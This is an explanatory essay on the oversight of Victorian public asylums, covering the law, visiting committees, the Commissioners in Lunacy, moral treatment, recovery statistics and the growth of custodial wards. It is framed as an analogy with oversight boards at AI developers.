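# Oversight boards at AI developers and the record of the Victorian asylums

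## What was a Victorian asylum, and who was meant to watch over it?

An oversight board sits outside an organisation's day-to-day management and is meant to hold the organisation to its purpose. Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have one, on the reasoning that a company under commercial pressure may drift from its original promises, and that people who do not depend on its sales can notice this and stop it. The boards are only a few years old, so nobody can yet say whether this works over decades. The public asylums of England and Wales had comparable oversight for much longer. Their founders promised humane care and hoped for cures, and Parliament gave the asylums both local visitors and national inspectors. The asylums still became large custodial institutions between about 1850 and 1930, although the visits and inspectors' reports continued. It remains unclear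 what the asylums' overseers lacked, and whether the new boards lack it too.

### Four kinds of institution

Victorian law distinguished asylums from hospitals, licensed houses and workhouses, and each had its own source of funding and its own inspection rules. People now use "asylum" more loosely, for almost any old mental hospital.

A county asylum was a public institution that a county built and ran with local taxes, known as rates. Some boroughs also had their own asylums. Nearly all the patients were paupers, which in law meant people who received or needed poor relief. A hospital, in this sense, was a charity supported by subscribers and run by a managing committee. A licensed house was a private madhouse, run as a business under a licence from the local magistrates or, in London, from the national inspectors. Some licensed houses served the well-off, while the huge ones at Hoxton and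 Bethnal Green in east London took in paupers at their parishes' expense.

Each kind of institution held a different mix of paupers and private patients. According to *State of Lunacy in England* (1851), a digest of an official report, county and borough asylums held 7,140 people on 1 January 1850, of whom 6,908 were paupers. The hospitals held 1,208, of whom 865 were private patients. London's licensed houses held 2,945, of whom about three in five were paupers.

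Workhouses, where parishes lodged the destitute, also held many lunatics (the legal term of the day). *Bureaucracy and Mental Illness* (Mellett, 1981) puts the known number in the workhouses of England and Wales at 8,986 in January 1847. *On the Condition of Lunacy in England* (1848) reports that the national inspectors reckoned parish officers had left out at least a third as many again. According to the same article, so many stayed in workhouses because a pauper cost about three shillings a week there and about eight in an asylum.

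The guardians, the local boards that ran poor relief from 1834, usually decided where a patient went, and price mattered to them. Murphy's *The administration of insanity in England 1800 to 1870* describes them weighing one institution against another. In 1845 the Whitechapel guardians were paying eleven shillings a week at a private house in Bow rather than 8s. 9d. at the Middlesex county asylum at Hanwell, partly because Bow was close and their staff knew the people who ran the house. Murphy argues more broadly that county asylums always shared the work with other institutions and private households, even at their peak. Workhouses held between a quarter and a third of those whom officials classed as lunatics or idiots.

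### The law, and the way in

Five dates give the outline.

- **1808.** Wynn's Act allowed county magistrates to build asylums from the rates but did not oblige them to.
- **1845.** Two companion Acts obliged every county to provide an asylum and created the Commissioners in Lunacy, a permanent national inspectorate. A survey the year before had found twenty-one counties with no asylum of any kind, public or private.
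- **1890.** The Lunacy Act gathered the earlier statutes into a single code, under which no institution could hold a private patient for more than a short emergency period without an order from a magistrate or judge.
- **1913.** The Mental Deficiency Act replaced the Commissioners with a Board of Control.
- **1930.** The Mental Treatment Act let people enter public asylums as voluntary patients and renamed the asylums "mental hospitals".

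The Irish Statute Book's *Lunacy Act 1890*, which includes Parliament's later amendments, sets out separate admission routes for paupers and private patients. For a pauper, the relieving officer, who handled poor relief in the district, had to tell a magistrate within three days of learning of the case. The magistrate examined the person, called in a doctor, and could sign the admission order with one medical certificate. For a private patient, a relative normally petitioned a magistrate or judge with two medical certificates. The petitioner also had to promise that he or someone he appointed would visit the patient at least every six months.

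Nobody had to make that promise for a pauper. The guardians who paid for a pauper's keep had a right to visit between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., but the asylum's own medical officer could turn them away by certifying that the visit would harm the patient.

In *Asylums* (1961), the sociologist Erving Goffman called places of this sort total institutions, where inmates are cut off from the outside and sleep, eat, work and amuse themselves among the same people and under the same authority. The term fits some Victorian patients better than others. Murphy cites a study of the Buckinghamshire asylum in which about half of all patients eventually left, three-quarters of those within a year of arriving. For the patients who stayed, Goffman's description explains why outside visitors mattered so much, since a patient with a complaint about the staff had few other people to tell.

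### The visiting committee

The closer of the two overseers was the visiting committee, a body of local laymen who were at first all magistrates. The *Lunatic Asylums Act 1853* (vLex) required the magistrates of a county without an asylum to provide one, through a committee they elected from among themselves. Elected county councils took over from the magistrates in 1889 and from then on appointed the committee every year, with at least seven members (Irish Statute Book).

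The visiting committee did much more than visit. It chose the site, agreed the plans and signed the building contracts. Within a year of the asylum's completion, it had to draw up general rules for running it. Those rules and the Act behind them were the asylum's founding charter, in the sense that they stated its purpose and bound it. The committee appointed the medical superintendent, the resident doctor who ran the asylum day to day, along with the chaplain, the clerk and the treasurer. It fixed their pay and could dismiss any of them. It also decided what the patients ate and set the weekly charge for each pauper, ordinarily up to fourteen shillings, which had to cover the salaries as well as the patients' keep.

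Nearly all the limits on the committee's powers concerned money and buildings. The committee could spend up to £400 a year on additions and improvements without asking anyone. Larger schemes generally needed the consent of the council, which paid for them out of county funds. Building plans and the general rules needed the consent of a Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary.

The same committee also inspected the asylum more often than anyone else. The Irish Statute Book's *Lunacy Act, 1890* required two or more members, at least once every two months, to inspect every part of the building together and see every patient, "so as to give everyone, as far as possible, full opportunity of complaint". They checked the admission papers of new arrivals and wrote their remarks in a visitors' book. Once a year the committee reported to the council on the state of the asylum, the conduct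 of its officers and the care of its patients.

The committee members of a county asylum inspected a building they or their predecessors had commissioned, judged a superintendent they had hired, and reported to the council that had picked them. Parliament did guard against conflicts of interest in licensed houses, whose owners made money by spending less on patients. The 1890 Act barred anyone who had held an interest in such a house within the past year from serving as a visitor, required at least one visitor to be a doctor, and required visitors to keep their meeting times secret so that no owner could hear of a visit in advance. Nobody profited from a county asylum, which is presumably why the drafters let its managers inspect it.

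An advantage of this arrangement was that the committee could improve bad food or sack a brutal attendant itself. An inspector with no share in the management would have had to persuade someone else to act. But the committee's members might not have seen faults in their own management.

A visiting committee, called a committee of visitors in the older statutes, oversaw each county asylum. "Board of visitors" was the usual term in English prisons, but in the 1890 Act it refers to the Chancery Visitors, separate officials who visited people whom a formal legal inquiry had found insane.

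### The Commissioners in Lunacy

The national inspectorate began in 1845 with eleven members. Five were laymen who served without pay and had little to do beyond attending meetings. The other six, three doctors and three lawyers, did the inspecting and earned £1,500 a year, which made up for the loss of private practice. Lord Ashley, the reforming politician who later became Earl of Shaftesbury, chaired the inspectorate from the start until his death in 1885.

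The 1845 Act named the first members. The Lord Chancellor, the minister who headed the judiciary, filled later vacancies, and patronage mattered a good deal. Mellett traced the twenty-eight professional Commissioners who took office between 1845 and 1900. Nine of the sixteen doctors owed their places to proven experience with insanity. None of the lawyers seems to have known the lunacy laws beforehand, except those who had first served as the Commission's secretary. William Frere, who joined in 1878, wrote to a relative who specialised in mental disease, "I know nothing about the subject. Send me your book." He then held the post for twenty-two years, and was one of eight Commissioners in the group who served for more than twenty. According to Mellett, these long careers made the Commission efficient but eventually dogmatic.

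The Board was tiny for its task. The first list of places it could inspect had 949 entries, including workhouses and gaols. Shaftesbury did not want more colleagues, and he told the Home Secretary that the Board's small size was one of its strengths because a larger one could not work so harmoniously.

The law required at least two Commissioners, one a doctor and one a barrister, to visit every county asylum once a year. The Irish Statute Book lists what they had to ask about: the building and its management, any use of coercion, the number of attendants for each class of patient, the paupers' diet, the occupations and amusements, and anything else they saw fit. The Act also required them to visit hospitals and licensed houses without notice, but the section on county asylums contains no such requirement.

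The Commissioners' power to correct a fault depended on where they found it. In London they licensed private houses and could refuse a licence. Elsewhere magistrates licensed the houses, and the Commissioners could only ask the Lord Chancellor to revoke a licence. If a charitable hospital ignored their written demands for six months, they could order it to stop taking patients, provided a Secretary of State agreed. They had no such power over a county asylum, where they could only report faults and leave the Secretary of State to decide what to do.

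The Commissioners still had some influence over new building, because every plan went to them for an opinion before the Home Secretary ruled on it. In the Commission's first years, the Middlesex magistrates wanted to add accommodation near Hanwell. The Commissioners objected that Hanwell was already too large and that the need lay in the east of the county, and they advised the Home Secretary to withhold consent. The magistrates held out until the next Home Secretary pressed them to give way. The Commissioners could also report that a county had failed to provide enough asylum places, and the Home Secretary could then order it to provide them. Neither power extended to what happened on the wards.

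The Commissioners could inspect Banstead Asylum, south of London, but could not release its patients. When they visited in October 1889, crowds of patients asked them for release. The Commissioners sent them to the visiting committee, "having ourselves no power in the matter", according to the passage that an MP read into Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the following August. Many replied that they never got the chance to speak to the committee. The Commissioners thought this an exaggeration, but they feared that the recent handover from magistrates to county council had disrupted the regular visits. The committee's chairman, who had served on it for ten years, first as a magistrate and then as a councillor, answered that the statutory visits had never lapsed and that councillors saw more of the patients than the magistrates had. The minister read out this reply, which may well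 have been true, but he quoted nobody on the point except the man whose committee was under criticism.

The Commissioners had even less power in workhouses. They could inspect them and recommend that a patient move to an asylum, but their report went to the central poor law authority. In 1859 they complained that the law gave them "no power to enforce" their recommendations.

Historians who have studied single counties disagree about how much weight the Commissioners' advice carried. Murphy summarises their studies as finding the Commissioners effective in Kent in the early years and "authoritative and successful" in Devon, but weak conciliators in the East Midlands. Murphy attributes the difference largely to the personality, negotiating skill and persistence of individual Commissioners.

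### The companies and their boards

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The company's founding charter, called the certificate of incorporation, states this purpose. An oversight board is a body outside the management whose task is to hold the company to that purpose. It may be a trust, a committee of a parent charity or a panel of outsiders. Some boards can elect directors or halt the release of a model, while others can only advise.

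## What did the founders promise, and did the first asylums deliver it?

Overseers need a stated purpose against which to judge an institution. Quakers in York wrote down the purpose of their asylum, the York Retreat, on 28 June 1792, four years before it admitted a patient. They proposed a house in an airy place near the city for thirty people "of all ranks", with a few acres for cows, a garden and exercise. They expected patients to be easier in their minds, and to recover sooner, in the care of people who shared their religion. A year later they gave their aim as the mitigation of misery and the "restoration of those, who are lost to civil and religious society". Daniel Hack Tuke still called the Retreat "the cradle of reform" in *Chapters in the History of the Insane in the British Isles* (1882).

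### The York Retreat

The fullest account of the Retreat's early years is *Description of the Retreat* (1813) by Samuel Tuke, a grandson of its founder. He traced the idea to a refused visit. In 1791 a Quaker woman entered another asylum near York, and her family, who lived far away, asked local Friends to visit her. The asylum turned them away, saying she was in no state to see strangers, and she died within weeks. William Tuke, a tea and coffee merchant, then persuaded Yorkshire's Quakers to found their own asylum. It let doctors and other people with a serious interest inspect every part of it at any reasonable hour. Samuel Tuke thought other asylums should do the same, because staff who never knew when a visitor might come would be less likely to neglect their patients.

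In the summer of 1797 the Retreat had fifteen patients. A superintendent, a housekeeper and five servants ran the house, and a physician came several times a week. The first physician, Thomas Fowler, gave bleeding, blisters and purges a fair trial and concluded that they did little for insanity. Warm baths seemed to help melancholy patients. The superintendent, George Jepson, found that a large supper of meat or cheese with good porter worked better than opium for sleepless, agitated patients.

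Otherwise the staff relied on moral treatment, which meant care through kindness, occupation, routine and self-control in place of chains and fear. Women sewed, knitted and helped in the house. Jepson asked men who knew farming or gardening for their advice. The matron gave tea parties, where patients wore their best clothes and competed in politeness. One very large man had been chained for so long before he arrived that his clothes fastened with strings, so that his keepers could change them without removing his irons. Jepson took the irons off, sat him down to supper with the superintendents, and told him that his treatment would depend on how he behaved. He often shouted and made threats, and Jepson sat with him until he calmed down. Nobody restrained him during his stay, and he went home recovered after about four months.

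The Retreat never had chains, but it restrained patients with strait-waistcoats and arm-straps, and held suicidal patients in bed with a harness. Tuke reported that in a year with about sixty-four patients, an average of no more than four were restrained or secluded at any one time. Attendants needed the superintendents' permission to use extra coercion. Tuke thought this rule essential because it obliged attendants to win the patients' good opinion.

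Tuke was describing his own family's project, and he warned readers that his attachment to it might bias his judgment. He also admitted that the building had faults. The asylum had outgrown its thirty places by 1799, and by 1812 it held sixty-six patients, some of them in a second house. It never became huge, and according to Rollin's *Religion as an index of the rise and fall of 'moral treatment'* (1994), it was still giving enlightened care two centuries after it opened.

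The Retreat's funding may have helped. Patients' fees covered most of the running costs, and Quaker gifts and subscriptions paid for much of the building. Tuke wanted the house always to depend on these gifts, because the need to earn them kept the managers alert. The donors belonged to the same small religious society as the patients, and any of them might one day have a relative there. Ratepayers who funded a county asylum seldom had that reason to care how it was run.

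### Hanwell and the end of mechanical restraint

The Middlesex magistrates opened their asylum at Hanwell, west of London, in 1831. *The Politics and Ideology of Non-Restraint* (Suzuki, 1995) describes how its first superintendent, William Ellis, tried to run a pauper institution as a family, with his wife as matron and himself reading prayers. Ellis made patients' work a regular part of asylum life. By 1837 he had cut the weekly cost of a patient from 9s. to 5s. 3d. by using that labour heavily and more than doubling the asylum's capacity. The ratepayers of one wealthy London parish still wanted Hanwell to be as frugal as a workhouse.

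Ellis resigned in 1838 after the visiting committee took away his power to appoint staff. Under his successor, James Millingen, the number of restraint instruments grew, according to a Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online. The committee dismissed Millingen, and John Conolly took over in June 1839.

A few weeks earlier, Conolly had visited the asylum at Lincoln on the advice of John Adams, a lawyer on Hanwell's visiting committee. Robert Gardiner Hill was already managing its 150 patients without mechanical devices such as straps and strait-waistcoats, a policy known as non-restraint. Hanwell was more than five times as large. Haw (1989) reports in *John Conolly and the treatment of mental illness in early Victorian England* that Conolly still ended mechanical restraint there within three months.

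Conolly needed more attendants to run the asylum without mechanical restraint. The ratio of attendants to patients rose from one in twenty-five to one in eighteen, which for 800 patients means about forty-four attendants instead of thirty-two. Most of the male attendants earned £25 a year, slightly more than a general servant. The magistrates raised the weekly charge by 60 per cent, and patients got more meat, bread and cheese. Conolly had rooms padded for violent patients, and he required attendants to record each use and report it to the medical staff. Some restraint continued at first. Women who tore their clothes wore strong dresses with a locked belt, and attendants held or briefly chained patients while a doctor applied blisters. Conolly later decided that mechanical restraint was never necessary.

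Conolly's main argument was that an attendant who could strap a patient down had no need to watch him. He wrote that restraint had been "the grand substitute for inspection, superintendence, cleanliness, and every kind attention". Two years after arriving at Hanwell, he followed up the patients he had found in restraints. By his account, all those still there behaved better, and some whom the staff had once thought dangerous now had regular work.

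Suzuki gives the magistrates and Conolly equal credit. The magistrates were competing with the central government over who ran the better prisons, and they wanted Hanwell to be a model. Adams alone wrote more than twenty articles for *The Lancet* defending non-restraint, under the name "A Looker-On". The visiting committee pushed its asylum towards the humane promise, spent money on it and defended it in public, but it also prized order for its own sake. In 1844 it put a former army officer, John Godwin, in charge above Conolly because it thought medical men had the wrong habits for running a large establishment. Godwin resigned in less than six months, and Conolly stayed on as visiting physician until 1852.

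By about 1910 Hanwell held 2,531 patients and had gone back to mechanical restraint. The Commissioners in Lunacy found that staff had used it on eleven patients since the previous inspection, for a total of 2,066 hours. Rollin calls this a betrayal of everything moral treatment had stood for, but the figures are less damning. If the inspections were a year apart, this was equivalent to keeping one patient restrained or secluded about a quarter of the time. The Retreat, in its most admired years, had up to four of its sixty-four patients restrained or secluded at once. The Commissioners also found that too few patients at Hanwell had useful work and too many were in bed, which bears more directly on the founders' promises.

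### Gaskell at Lancaster

Hanwell had at least begun with humane intentions, whereas Lancaster, which opened in 1816, had been custodial from the start. *Lancaster Asylum in the 1850s and 1860s*, by Walton, Hogg and Hurley, describes an early regime of leg-irons, strait-waistcoats and huge doses of purgatives. When Samuel Gaskell became superintendent in 1840, the asylum had over 500 patients and a staff used to the old ways. He removed the restraints, along with nineteen tons of iron bars and gates. He landscaped the grounds, set patients to work, and brought in books, sport and regular amusements.

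Most of this comes from the asylum's own annual reports, and Walton and colleagues doubt that attendants were always as kind in private as in public. The threat of seclusion or a plunge bath never fully disappeared. The reforms also did not raise the proportion of patients who left cured, although the workhouses were by then sending in many people whom nobody expected to recover. After Gaskell left in 1849, patient numbers grew faster than the money the magistrates would spend, and his successor lost touch with the wards. In 1870 an inquiry into a patient's violent death found that unsupervised attendants had been routinely brutal.

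Lancaster is good evidence that a determined superintendent could make a harsh asylum much kinder within a few years. It also suggests that the change depended heavily on him. The visiting committee had the power to keep the reforms going by providing more staff and supervising more closely, but it did not do enough of either.

### How the asylums counted recoveries

Conolly claimed that asylums could cure half of all recent cases, and perhaps two-thirds. Yet Haw, citing Conolly's own book, puts Hanwell's cure rate for 1835 to 1845 at 6 per cent, the second lowest of any county asylum. Both numbers could be true, because Conolly's claim covered only recent cases, while most people reached Hanwell from the workhouses after years of illness.

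At the Retreat, recent cases recovered far more often than old ones. Tuke set out the results for all 149 cases admitted up to the end of 1811, and called a case recent if the illness had lasted no more than twelve months. Patients recovered in 40 of the 61 recent cases (66 per cent) and 16 of the 88 old ones (18 per cent), which gave an overall rate of 38 per cent. A reader who knew only the rate for recent cases would expect far too many recoveries in an asylum full of long-standing ones.

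The choice of denominator could change the result even more. At Lancaster in the 1850s and 1860s, patients who left cured or improved made up as little as 4.6 per cent of the residents in one year, but a third or more of a year's admissions. The residents included everyone who had not recovered in earlier years, so their number kept growing and the rate per resident fell, even when new patients did as well as before. An asylum that has 1,000 residents, admits 150 people in a year and discharges 50 as recovered has a recovery rate of 33 per cent of admissions but 5 per cent of residents.

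Relapses could also inflate the recovery rate. One of the Retreat's patients left recovered in April 1810, came back two months later, and left recovered again in September 1812. Tuke counted this as one admission and one recovery, but an asylum that added up its discharges would have counted two of each. If ten people enter, five recover, and three of those relapse, return and recover again, such an asylum would report eight recoveries from thirteen admissions, or 62 per cent, although only half its patients ever recovered.

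Tuke warned against comparing asylums without knowing whom they admitted, how long they kept them and what they meant by "cured". Magistrates and superintendents had less reason to be so careful, because magistrates wanted high numbers of cures to justify the cost to ratepayers, and superintendents wanted the magistrates' support. In 1837 an MP, Henry Gally Knight, asked the House of Commons to investigate Ellis's statistics at Hanwell, but he had no solid evidence and the motion failed. Conolly published much more detailed tables. By 1842 he was writing that most people with insanity could not recover, and that the real gain from non-restraint was the happiness of the people who stayed.

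### How large was too large?

The founders of the Retreat planned for thirty patients and defended that number against Quakers who thought it too many. Tuke objected to very large asylums because the superintendent could not observe every patient and had to leave most of them to keepers who were often unfit for the work. Conolly thought an asylum should have 250 patients. Haw says Conolly believed individual treatment became impossible above that number, while Suzuki finds him more worried that a very large asylum would lose its uniformity. Hanwell already held more than three times that many patients when Conolly arrived, and the county kept enlarging it, to his dismay. By 1910 it had ten times as many patients as he had recommended.

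### Kindness as a form of control

Moral treatment was also a way of making people behave, as Tuke openly said. The staff sorted patients into classes by how orderly they were, and told them that their comforts depended on their conduct. He compared the method to the sensible upbringing of children. It relied chiefly on what he called the "desire of esteem". Patients who wanted the staff to think well of them would struggle to hide their symptoms, and the struggle would strengthen their self-control. The building was also part of the method. Quakers in the World's *The Retreat, York, England* describes locks cased in leather, window bars made to look like frames, and an uncrossable garden wall sunk almost out of sight.

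The philosopher Michel Foucault argued in *Madness and Civilization* (1961) that this was worse than chains. Birkbeck's *Madness*, an introduction to the subject, summarises his view that the asylum put patients in a "moral imprisonment", in which they watched and judged themselves by their keepers' values. It notes that critics have found his evidence weak. Fears (1978), in *The "Moral Treatment" of Insanity*, takes Foucault seriously but points out that he used very few English sources, and that some of those were not very scholarly.

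Tuke answered that patients had been far worse off before, and that self-control allowed them to leave. He described a man whose family had kept him at home for twenty years, mostly chained and usually naked. At the Retreat, the man wore clothes and seldom needed even arm-straps. Another man in much the same condition had almost lost the use of his limbs and had to be led about like an infant when he arrived. He learned to walk unaided, and when a friend asked what he called the place, he replied, "Eden, Eden, Eden."

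These cases show that some patients gained a great deal from the exchange, but they do not refute Foucault, who never denied that the chains came off. Tuke also saw the danger in giving staff so much influence over patients' minds. He quoted Montesquieu's remark that anyone with power tends to abuse it until he meets a limit, and said everyone concerned with asylums should remember it.

The criticism fits Hanwell better than York. A doctor must know a patient to win his esteem, and one doctor could not know 800 people. Conolly thought long conversations with patients "generally useless, and now and then mischievous", and put his effort into the building, the timetable and the attendants. He toured the wards at midnight in soft slippers made so that nobody would hear him.

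## How did places of treatment become places of custody?

On 1 January 1851, the asylums, hospitals and licensed houses of England and Wales held 16,456 people, according to *State of Lunacy in England*. Eleven years later they held 26,200, and about nine-tenths of the extra patients were paupers. In the last five of those years, the total rose by almost 5,000, but the number of patients whom doctors hoped to cure barely changed. *The Present State of Lunacy in England and Wales* (1857) gives 3,227 curable patients out of 21,344, and *The State of Lunacy in Great Britain* (1862) gives 3,244 out of 26,200.

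### The growth in numbers

Most of the new patients went to county and borough asylums. The table shows how many patients were there on 1 January of each year. The figures from 1900 onwards come from a minister's written answer in Hansard (1925), and the average for 1890 comes from The Open University.

| Year | Patients | Asylums | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 7,140 | – | – |
| 1857 | 14,309 | 37 | 387 |
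| 1862 | 19,655 | – | – |
| 1890 | – | – | over 800 |
| 1900 | 74,004 | 79 | 937 |
| 1914 | 105,504 | 97 | 1,088 |
| 1925 | 105,399 | 97 | 1,087 |

Between 1857 and 1914 the counties and boroughs built sixty more asylums and let the average one nearly triple in size. London's were larger still. In 1929 Colney Hatch had 2,561 patients and Hanwell had 2,387, according to London County Council figures.

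The census partly fills the gap in the 1870s and 1880s, although it also counted people outside asylums. A Vision of Britain's *Number and Proportion of the Insane at each Census from 1871-1911* gives 69,019 people recorded as insane in 1871, 84,503 in 1881, 97,383 in 1891 and 161,993 in 1911. Their share of the population rose by almost half over those forty years.

The number of pauper patients rose by 7,221 between 1849 and 1859, but this did not necessarily mean that more people were becoming insane. The number of private patients did not rise, once the Commissioners in Lunacy had allowed for changes in whom they counted. In a report quoted in *The State of Lunacy in England* (1861), the Commissioners concluded that officials were finding cases they had once missed, that parishes were sending more people to asylums, and that patients lived longer once they got there. They also compared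 two Kent boroughs of about the same size. Maidstone, which had long sent its insane paupers to the county asylum, had twice as many on its books as Canterbury, which had made no provision for them.

The flat number of private patients is stronger evidence than the two boroughs, which are too few to show much. Clouston, who ran an Edinburgh asylum, was still making much the same case a generation later. In *Modern Medico-Psychology and Psychiatry* (1894), he put the number of insane people supported from the rates at 90,000, up from 16,821 in 1844, and argued that most of the increase was people who had previously gone without care.

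### Recoveries, deaths and staff

The recovery rate did not fall sharply as the asylums grew. In 1861 county and borough asylums recorded 2,220 recoveries against 6,268 admissions, or 35 per cent. The Kent county asylum reported 35.7 per cent in 1899, which *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1901), a column in the magazine *The Hospital*, called a little below average. These rates agree with the estimate in Crompton's *Lunatics* (2011) that about two-thirds of the people sent to a pauper asylum did not recover.

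Death rates were also steady until the First World War. In the mid-1850s, about 11 per cent of residents in institutions of all kinds died each year. Crammer (1992), in *Extraordinary Deaths of Asylum Inpatients during the 1914-1918 War*, gives 10 to 11 per cent for the public asylums just before the war.

The decline in discharge rates seems to have come late. According to Hilton's *Shackles and Chains* (2020), about 40 per cent of patients in the late Victorian period left within a year of admission, and the proportion then fell as long-term patients filled the wards.

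The ratio of staff to patients had even improved on paper. Conolly had one attendant for every eighteen patients. By 1914 the London County Council, which ran nine asylums with about 19,000 patients, aimed for one member of staff to ten patients by day and one to seventy at night. Doctors were much scarcer. Hilton describes a typical English asylum as having four doctors for every 1,000 patients, along with about 120 ward staff. Emil Kraepelin's psychiatric clinic in Munich had sixteen doctors for 120 beds, although it could transfer long-term patients to nearby asylums.

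### How long-stay patients filled the wards

An asylum can fill with long-stay patients even while most newcomers go home. Suppose A people enter each year, a share c of them stay long term, and a fraction d of the long-stay patients leave or die each year. The long-stay wards gain cA people a year and stop growing when they lose as many, which happens when they hold cA/d people.

As a purely illustrative example, if A is 200, c is 0.4 and d is 0.1, the wards take in 80 long-stay patients a year and the number of patients grows towards 800. If the wards start empty and each year's losses are a tenth of the patients present at the start of that year, they hold 80 people after one year, then 152, 217, 275 and 328 in the following years. An asylum with 300 long-stay beds would fill them in under five years, even though it sends home 60 per cent of the people it admits.

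Small changes in c and d make a large difference to the size of the wards. If better food and drier rooms help patients live longer, so that d falls to 0.08, the wards grow towards 1,000 instead of 800. If c also rises to 0.5, because more of the newcomers have been ill for years, they grow towards 1,250. Good physical care therefore made the crowding worse. In three London licensed houses that took paupers, more than 18 per cent of patients died each year in the five years to 1843, and the Commissioners named the lower death rates since then as one cause of the rising numbers.

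The Commissioners also followed all 7,708 people admitted in 1857. By the end of 1859, 35.6 per cent had recovered and 26 per cent were still in an asylum. As at the Retreat, the outcome depended heavily on how long people had been ill before admission. Among those ill for less than a month, 51 per cent recovered and 15 per cent remained, compared with 5 per cent and 63 per cent among those ill for six years or more.

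People at the time could see the wards filling but often misjudged how fast. When Lancashire opened two new asylums in 1851, a reviewer thought the county had enough room "for many years to come". Ten years later *The State of Lunacy in England* compared the whole system to trying to dry up a stream by storing its water in reservoirs at the mouth. It roughly estimated that for every patient cured, two became "life-pensioners" of the public. *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1901) reports that in 1899 the superintendent at Hull warned his committee that the asylum, which then had 546 patients, would run out of space in a little over five years.

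### Earlswood

The same arithmetic applied at Earlswood in Surrey, a charity with a narrower founding purpose than a county asylum. *Earlswood as It Is* (1890) credits the asylum's foundation to Andrew Reed, a Nonconformist minister who campaigned for children with severe learning disabilities, then called idiots. The asylum was meant to teach these children and send them home more capable. *The Need of Idiot Asylums* (1899) says that Earlswood and two similar asylums normally kept children for a limited number of years. At the Royal Albert Asylum in Lancaster, subscribers elected the free patients for terms of seven years, according to *Notes of a Visit to Some of the Asylums of Great Britain*.

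Earlswood had problems almost from the start. *John Langdon Down*, a biographical article, describes what the Commissioners in Lunacy found there in the 1850s. The asylum had about 400 residents, and children slept fifteen or twenty to a room. Staff beat them, hygiene was poor, and many died of typhus and tuberculosis. The Commissioners were furious, and Down, after whom Down's syndrome is named, took over as chief physician.

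Reed's supporters had wanted the school to send children back to their own homes. By the 1890s visitors were praising Earlswood. *Asylum for Idiots* (1891) describes how patient teaching enabled children who could not lift a spoon to do useful work. For older inmates who could "never fight their own battles in the world", it says the aim was a happier life inside. *Earlswood Asylum* reports that at a fundraising dinner in 1893, when Earlswood had more than 600 patients, the chairman said it was less an asylum than "a training school, a hospital, and a beautiful home".

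*The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1904) records that in one year at Earlswood, 34 of about 520 inmates left improved and 13 died. At that rate, the average stay would be about eleven years. If everyone had left after seven years, as free patients at the Royal Albert were supposed to, about 74 would have left each year.

Nearly three-quarters of those who left Earlswood that year left alive, so it was still only partly a place of lifelong care. At the Kent county asylum in 1899, 211 patients died and only 149 left recovered or improved.

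The difficulty was what to do with a child who had grown up without becoming independent. *The Need of Idiot Asylums* recommended that county asylums build annexes for such children, as four had already done. A child who grew too old for the school there was "merely transferred to the adult part of the house". The article presented this as an advantage because families no longer had to find another place, but it did not discuss whether anyone would still try to get the child home.

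### Cheap buildings, the 1874 grant and the workhouses

By 1857 the Commissioners thought Hanwell and Colney Hatch were too big, and they wanted counties to build simpler, cheaper asylums instead of enlarging old ones. *The Present State of Lunacy in England and Wales* agreed. It repeated Tuke's objection to very large asylums and warned that they would become permanent refuges and shut out recent cases that they might have cured. The average asylum nevertheless more than doubled in size over the next thirty years.

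Even small new asylums gave patients little room. Bristol's, built for 200, allowed just over 500 cubic feet of air per patient in its large dormitories. The official standard at the time was 600 cubic feet for a healthy soldier in barracks and 1,200 for one in hospital. Overcrowding later reduced the space further. *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1905) reports that the Salop and Montgomery asylum had space for 751 patients and held 833. In 1899, Kent had nearly 600 patients from other counties under contract, while the Commissioners were complaining of widespread overcrowding.

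Earlswood also suffered from cheap construction. In 1904 its chairman and two colleagues wrote to *The Hospital* about serious structural defects, which they blamed on faulty work in the original buildings. They still mentioned "proper tuition", but put more emphasis on the relief the asylum gave poor mothers by taking in a difficult child (Hull, Holman and Howard, 1904, *Earlswood Asylum*).

Central government began to share the cost of pauper patients in 1874, with a grant of four shillings a week for each one in an asylum. According to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told MPs that May that he would not extend it to workhouses. At 1840s prices, an asylum place cost five shillings a week more than a workhouse place, and a grant of this size would have cut the difference to one shilling. Many writers have therefore blamed the grant for filling the asylums with incurable people.

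Ellis (2006), in *The Asylum, the Poor Law, and a Reassessment of the Four-Shilling Grant*, examined the records of two Yorkshire county asylums and the Commissioners' reports, and found little evidence that the grant changed the number of patients or the kind of people admitted. Two asylums in one county cannot settle the question for the whole country. But the number of people in county and borough asylums almost tripled between 1850 and 1862, before the grant began, so the grant cannot have started the growth.

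Transfers from workhouses to asylums had begun well before the grant. The Commissioners visited workhouses and had many patients moved, and an Act of 1861 spread the cost of asylum care across a whole union of parishes, which gave poor parishes less reason to keep people out of asylums. These transfers raised c because many of the people moved had been ill for years. They did not empty the workhouses, however. On 1 January 1857, another 12,297 insane people were living in workhouses or with relatives and friends, and officials kept finding more.

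In 1914 the guardians were still trying to move expensive patients into asylums. Hilton describes a dispute over Ellen Q, a disturbed woman of eighty in the Barnet workhouse infirmary. The guardians were paying two nurses to look after her and wanted to send her to Napsbury asylum. Napsbury's visiting committee refused because it was short of beds for women and was keeping them for patients who more obviously needed an asylum.

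### The Acts of 1890 and 1913

Lawyers did much to shape the Lunacy Act 1890, whose main purpose was to prevent wrongful confinement. It probably also lengthened stays. Public money could not pay for outpatient clinics or for voluntary patients in asylums, so poor people could get no specialist help until they were ill enough for a magistrate to certify them. When one former patient came back to an asylum and asked to be let in, the staff had to refuse.

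Leaving was also slow. A medical officer and two members of the visiting committee had to approve each discharge, and it often took time to bring them together. The Act recommended a period of trial leave with a cash allowance, but committees often overlooked this recommendation. The Act's penalties also made superintendents cautious. Mary Riggall, a patient who wrote a memoir, recalled a woman who went home and came back within a week after throwing a knife at her doctor. The superintendent told Riggall that if people returned so quickly, "the doctors outside will say I don't know my job."

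Psychiatrists loathed the Act. Lionel Weatherly wanted to burn it, and others argued that it let curable people become incurable. Patients who arrived early did recover at much better rates, but some short illnesses would have ended without treatment, so those rates do not prove that earlier admission would have cured the rest. The psychiatrists also stood to gain professionally from clinics of their own. In any case, the average asylum already held more than 800 people when the Act passed.

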